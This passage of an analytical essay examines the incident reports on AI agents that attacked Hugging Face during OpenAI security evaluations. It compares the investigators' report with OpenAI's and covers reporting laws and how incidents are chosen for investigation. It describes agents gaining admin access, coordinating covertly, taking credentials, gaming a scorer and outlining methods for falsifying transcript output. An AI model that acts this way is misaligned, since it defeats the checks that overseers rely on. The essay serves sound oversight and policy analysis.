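A second alert followed on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had made the repository unavailable. This time, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. The responders took the repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Security evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed or why the agents' communication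 mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In both cases, people received the alert and investigated it, and the failure came in interpreting it and deciding what to do. An earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had decided differently.

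Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that stops an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

Under this rule, uncertainty on 27 June would have favoured stopping the run. But the rule is practical only if severe alerts are fairly rare. The monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 42 alerts an hour, each with a 30-minute deadline. The teams would soon be pausing harmless runs because they had no time to check them, and their colleagues would press for a higher alert threshold.

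## Incident reports written for outside readers

Someone who receives an alert can open the trace and check it, but regulators, journalists and customers usually can't, so they depend on incident reports. On 26 August 2026, the outside investigators published a 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI published a 38-page one. The two reports cover many of the same events, so comparing them shows how an author's choices affect what readers learn.

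### From logs to an account

Someone writing an incident report selects events from the logs, puts them in order, names the actors, explains why they acted, and indicates how certain all of this is. Any of these steps can confuse readers.

Wijk and colleagues refer to at least 30 agents by the names the agents used on the message board, such as 38148c and LLDPC756D. The names of the two most important agents, PHASEONE10841 and PHASEONE[big], are easy to confuse. PHASEONE10841 founded the board, and PHASEONE[big] coordinated much of the cheating. The "[big]" stands in for part of the name that OpenAI redacted. At one point the authors credit PHASEONE10841 with assignments that they elsewhere attribute to PHASEONE[big], probably by mistake.

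OpenAI avoids this problem by naming no agents, but its readers can't always tell whether the same agent took two actions. It writes that "an internal-only research agent" found Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and uses the same phrase for the agent that uploaded a malicious dataset the next day. Readers can learn only from the other report that 38148c did both.

Several timelines also run side by side. A reader who wants to know when the agents started their message board can find four answers:

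- 12 May, when an agent posted the first message on an earlier version of the repository;
- 16:01 UTC on 8 July, according to OpenAI's table of events;
- by 17:00 that day, when agents were using a different board that never became popular;
- about 23:00, when PHASEONE10841 asked for help on the main board.

The second and fourth answers probably describe the same board. PHASEONE10841 learned to create directories about seven hours before it used one to send a message, so OpenAI seems to have counted an early test as the first post.

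Caveats and redactions add to what a reader has to remember. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' original reasoning, so they paraphrased other excerpts. Curly brackets mark a paraphrase, angle brackets mark a part they did not fully understand, and square brackets mark a redaction. They explain most of this notation in one of more than 120 footnotes. The notation is transparent and useful, but a reader who misses that footnote may mistake a paraphrase for a quotation.

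### The two reports side by side

| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, mostly from 7 to 13 July | Events from April to July, including the break-in at OpenAI, the company's response and its plans |
| Order | Main findings, limitations, detailed answers, methods | Test environment, events, response, lessons, plans, table of events |
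| Summary | Bullet points on page 3 | Introduction on pages 4 and 5 |
| Figures | More than a dozen charts and diagrams | A few charts |
| Uncertainty | A long section on limitations, and caveats throughout | Mostly single phrases, such as "first confirmed" or "no evidence" |

Someone who reads only the first three pages of the report by Wijk and colleagues learns most of its conclusions, including how many agents were involved, that the agents were interested in the scorer, and that they tried to falsify their own transcripts. The reader also learns that unreliable AI agents did much of the analysis.

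The same reader would miss how much influence OpenAI had over the text. According to page 4, the company could redact any non-public information and also commented on structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, the authors add that they knew they might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their judgment calls. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader needs to know about these influences to decide how far to trust the report.

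The first three pages of OpenAI's report contain only the cover and the table of contents. Many headings are full sentences, so the table of contents gives some idea of the argument. According to one heading, the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. A reader who stops after these pages does not learn how many agents took part, what they took, or how long they went unnoticed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post from the same day, is better for a hurried reader because it opens with a paragraph on what happened.

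The table at the end of OpenAI's report lists 69 events, some only a minute apart. It leaves out 27 June, when staff investigated an alert and advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI describes that decision only on page 8. The table covers "key technical events", which may explain the omission, but a reader judging the company's oversight needs to know about that decision more than about most of the 69 events.

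The reports also disagree about how many working credentials 38148c found on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues report two, while OpenAI reports 14. They may have counted at different times, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not resolve the difference.

The disagreement about motive is more important. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The second explanation seems more likely, since the agents could already generate any flag. The motive also affects the remedy. If the agents wanted to learn about the scorer, hiding the solutions would not have removed their reason to attack.

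### What readers took from them

Before the two reports appeared, journalists mostly described the attack as a theft of answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. After the reports came out, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) corrected this in the same magazine. Forlini relied partly on a statement from the investigators and a thread that METR posted on X, so these short versions may have helped correct the story as much as the 91 pages did.

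Forlini also wrote that "a few" of the ExploitGym tasks might be impossible, but the developers' estimate, on page 29 of the investigators' report, is 30 to 40%. She noticed that OpenAI's report omitted several things, including the exact prompt, all code, and the agents' real messages. Hugging Face's July report is slightly shorter but includes code and evidence from its systems.

Other readers of the 38-page report focused on the parts closest to their work, and all three accounts here are fair. Axios led with the warnings OpenAI had missed. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for corporate security teams, criticised the company's monitoring and governance. CyberScoop's headline was that, according to OpenAI, the behaviour behind the attack had formed in May.

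Some outside readers had to write their own account. OpenAI first gave a detailed chronology in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) built a written timeline from a video of the talk, almost three weeks before OpenAI published one.

### Experiments on readers

Few researchers have tested how well people understand incident reports, and there seems to be no published experiment with reports on AI agents. The closest evidence comes from much shorter texts.

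In a 1972 experiment, John Bransford and Marcia Johnson read people a vague passage about washing clothes. People who knew the topic beforehand recalled about twice as many ideas as those who learned it afterwards or not at all. This supports putting the main finding first in an incident report, so that readers can see how each detail relates to it.

In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert tested how people respond to corrections, using messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many people remembered the correction but still used the paint to explain the smoke. They did this less when the correction came with another cause, such as arson. People who read in July that the agents had stolen answers may likewise keep relying on that explanation, although Wijk and colleagues offer another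 motive to replace it.

Derek Heraghty and colleagues (2018) gave each of 93 people one of three reports on the same workplace accident, written in different styles. The style affected which remedies they recommended. If this also holds for AI incidents, a regulator's response could depend partly on who wrote the report it read first.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach warns that plain language can make an inaccurate report easier to read without making it accurate. He recommends dated corrections so that readers can see what changed and why.

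### One passage in layers

Wijk and colleagues spend about four pages on how agents learned to falsify their transcripts. This condensed paraphrase keeps roughly their order:

> On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE[big] divided the work between itself and two other agents. That afternoon, GSTX[big] posted a way to add false text before a command's real output. DUPB asked whether this could fake a flag, C5DFB extended it to the codes that commands return, and PHASEONE10841 repeated it. On 11 July, LLDPC756D found a way to suppress the real output, DAVJUL7 replaced the process that handled commands, and KAM1196A altered the commands themselves.

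The paragraph is accurate, but a reader meets eight names before learning how serious the falsification was. A layered version starts with the finding:

> Agents learned to make their transcripts show false command results, but the investigators found only small tests of this.

The second layer introduces only the actors that a reader needs:

| Agent | Part in the work |
|---|---|
| PHASEONE[big] | Assigned the first tasks |
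| GSTX[big] | Published the first method that spread widely |
| LLDPC756D | Found a way to hide the real result |
| DAVJUL7 | Found a way to replace the process that ran commands |

The third gives the order of events:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, morning | The work begins |
| 9 July, about 17:00 | Other agents learn of the first popular method |
| 9 July, end of day | At least 30 agents have altered a result |
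| 11 July, about 02:00 | An agent hides a real result completely |
| 11 July, about 08:30 | An agent replaces the process that runs commands |

The last layer gives the evidence and its limits. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". A model's search found at least 96 transcripts with altered results, but the investigators know it missed some. At least three agents seem to have altered results before GSTX[big], whose method was the first to spread, though the times are estimates. More skilful falsification might leave no visible trace, so the findings cover only what the investigators could detect.

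A reader can stop after any layer without being misled, provided the first sentence includes the main limitation. If that sentence had ended at "false command results", many readers would have assumed that the whole investigation rested on forged records. The layered version is longer than the paragraph, and it leaves out agents that would matter to someone studying how the method spread. Links from each row to the transcripts would help that reader, if the company allowed them.

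### How aviation investigators do it

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the international standard for aircraft accident investigation, divides the body of a final report into factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The factual part has fixed headings, such as the history of the flight, the crew, the weather and the flight recorders. A reader who has seen one report knows where to look in the next, and can accept the facts while rejecting the analysis.

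Neither report of 26 August separates the two so clearly. Wijk and colleagues explain the agents' motives while narrating what they did, and OpenAI's account of events includes remarks on what its controls were meant to achieve. A standard AI report could use fixed headings for the models, their instructions, the tools they could use, the alerts, and the gaps in the logs. These headings would also make omissions easier to see. If the section on instructions had been empty, every reader could have seen the omission that Forlini had to notice for herself.

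Aviation investigators also take longer. Under Annex 13, they should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and a final report within 12 months if possible. Wijk and colleagues published 28 days after first arriving at OpenAI, so their report is closer to a preliminary one. They also call their answers preliminary.

In aviation, the company under investigation has less control over the process. The US National Transportation Safety Board lets airlines and manufacturers help establish the facts and submit their own conclusions, but it determines the probable cause itself and publishes many of the underlying records. It also has the legal power to demand evidence, whereas METR needed OpenAI's invitation.

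Well-structured reports can still be long. The final report on Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, runs to more than 200 pages and took three years. People investigating AI incidents probably need the structure even more, because an aircraft has only a few pilots and two flight recorders, while an AI incident can involve 1,200 actors.

### When reports outrun their readers

Hospitals show what can happen when an organisation collects incident reports faster than it can study them. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), the safety researcher Carl Macrae argued that health services had borrowed incident reporting from aviation but focused too much on collecting reports and too little on investigating them. In the same year, Imogen Mitchell and colleagues published interviews with 11 patient-safety experts, who described problems including poor processing of reports and too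 little visible action afterwards.

By the late 2010s, England's national system received about two million reports a year. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 167,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 87 people. National reviewers concentrated on incidents that had caused death or severe harm, which made up less than 1% of the total. This was sensible, but a new danger could go unnoticed in the rest until it seriously hurt someone.

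NASA's reporting system for American aviation receives fewer reports, roughly 100,000 a year, and has the staff to read them. At least two analysts screen each report. They can issue a warning quickly, and they combine several reports of the same event into one record.

England later became more selective. In 2017 it created a national body to carry out up to about 30 investigations a year. Since 2022, new rules have let hospitals choose which incidents to investigate in depth based on what they might learn, not only on how much harm occurred. It is too early to be confident that this makes patients safer, but it at least keeps the number of investigations to what investigators can handle.

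### Legal duties to report

Lawmakers are now creating similar systems for AI.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, probably with the delayed high-risk rules, from December 2027 |
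| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (frontier models) | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
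| New York's RAISE Act (frontier models) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The required reports are short. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. New York's law also requires a brief statement. Article 73 lets a company submit an incomplete report first and complete it later, but the company must also investigate the incident.

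Short forms are easy to read but hard to check, and they arrive before anyone understands a complicated incident. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, before the outside investigation began, and a 15-day deadline on 4 August, when the investigators still had only their first, unrepresentative set of transcripts. Early reports still help contain harm, but the recipient has to expect corrections and have someone to read them.

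It is also unclear whether these laws would cover the Hugging Face attack. Most of SB 53's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents evaded some of OpenAI's automated checks, so lawyers could argue either way. OpenAI does not mention a filing with any regulator.

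Little public information exists on how many people will read the reports, or whether they will have the skills to question them. In California, the reports go to an agency that mainly handles wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. Almost any office could manage a few dozen one-page statements a year, but not full reports like the two from August. Reading those 129 pages carefully could take most of a working day, and checking them would take much longer. Regulators will probably need a small technical staff and a rule for choosing which cases deserve more work.

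### Which incidents deserve a full investigation

In July 2026, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them closely. The investigations would cover what the agents did and why, whether they deceived people or worked together, how training produced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies would address the cause.

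METR had already documented 44 incidents at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Hugging Face investigation took 18 working days on site and $400,000 in API credits. At that rate, investigating all 44 would take 792 working days and almost $18 million, not counting the time to write the reports. Most incidents are far smaller, but even a tenth of that effort would be a lot for a nonprofit.

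The investigation of August fell well short of METR's proposal:

| What METR wants for investigators | What they had in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Access to every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Most of the relevant transcripts, but no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
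| Searches of training data | None, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI searched its own training records and found that cheating had increased during the training that contributed to the main model. No outside investigator has checked this finding. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The August investigation was a narrower one.

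The proposal still needs a way to decide which incidents are most serious. In a separate overview of its work, METR (2026) places incidents on a chart with two scales. Overreach measures how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits, and deceptiveness measures what it did to avoid detection or conceal evidence. The Hugging Face attack would score very high on overreach. Its deceptiveness score would depend on whether fooling an automated grader counts as deception, because the agents tried hard to do that but seldom tried to mislead people.

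Neither scale measures how much people would learn from an investigation. On 27 June, when OpenAI's staff let the run continue, the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face. A rule based on harm would have ranked the incident low, although this was the best time to investigate. OpenAI now plans to escalate incidents in which agents try to cross security boundaries or coordinate without authorisation, which would cover a case like this before it harms anyone outside the company.
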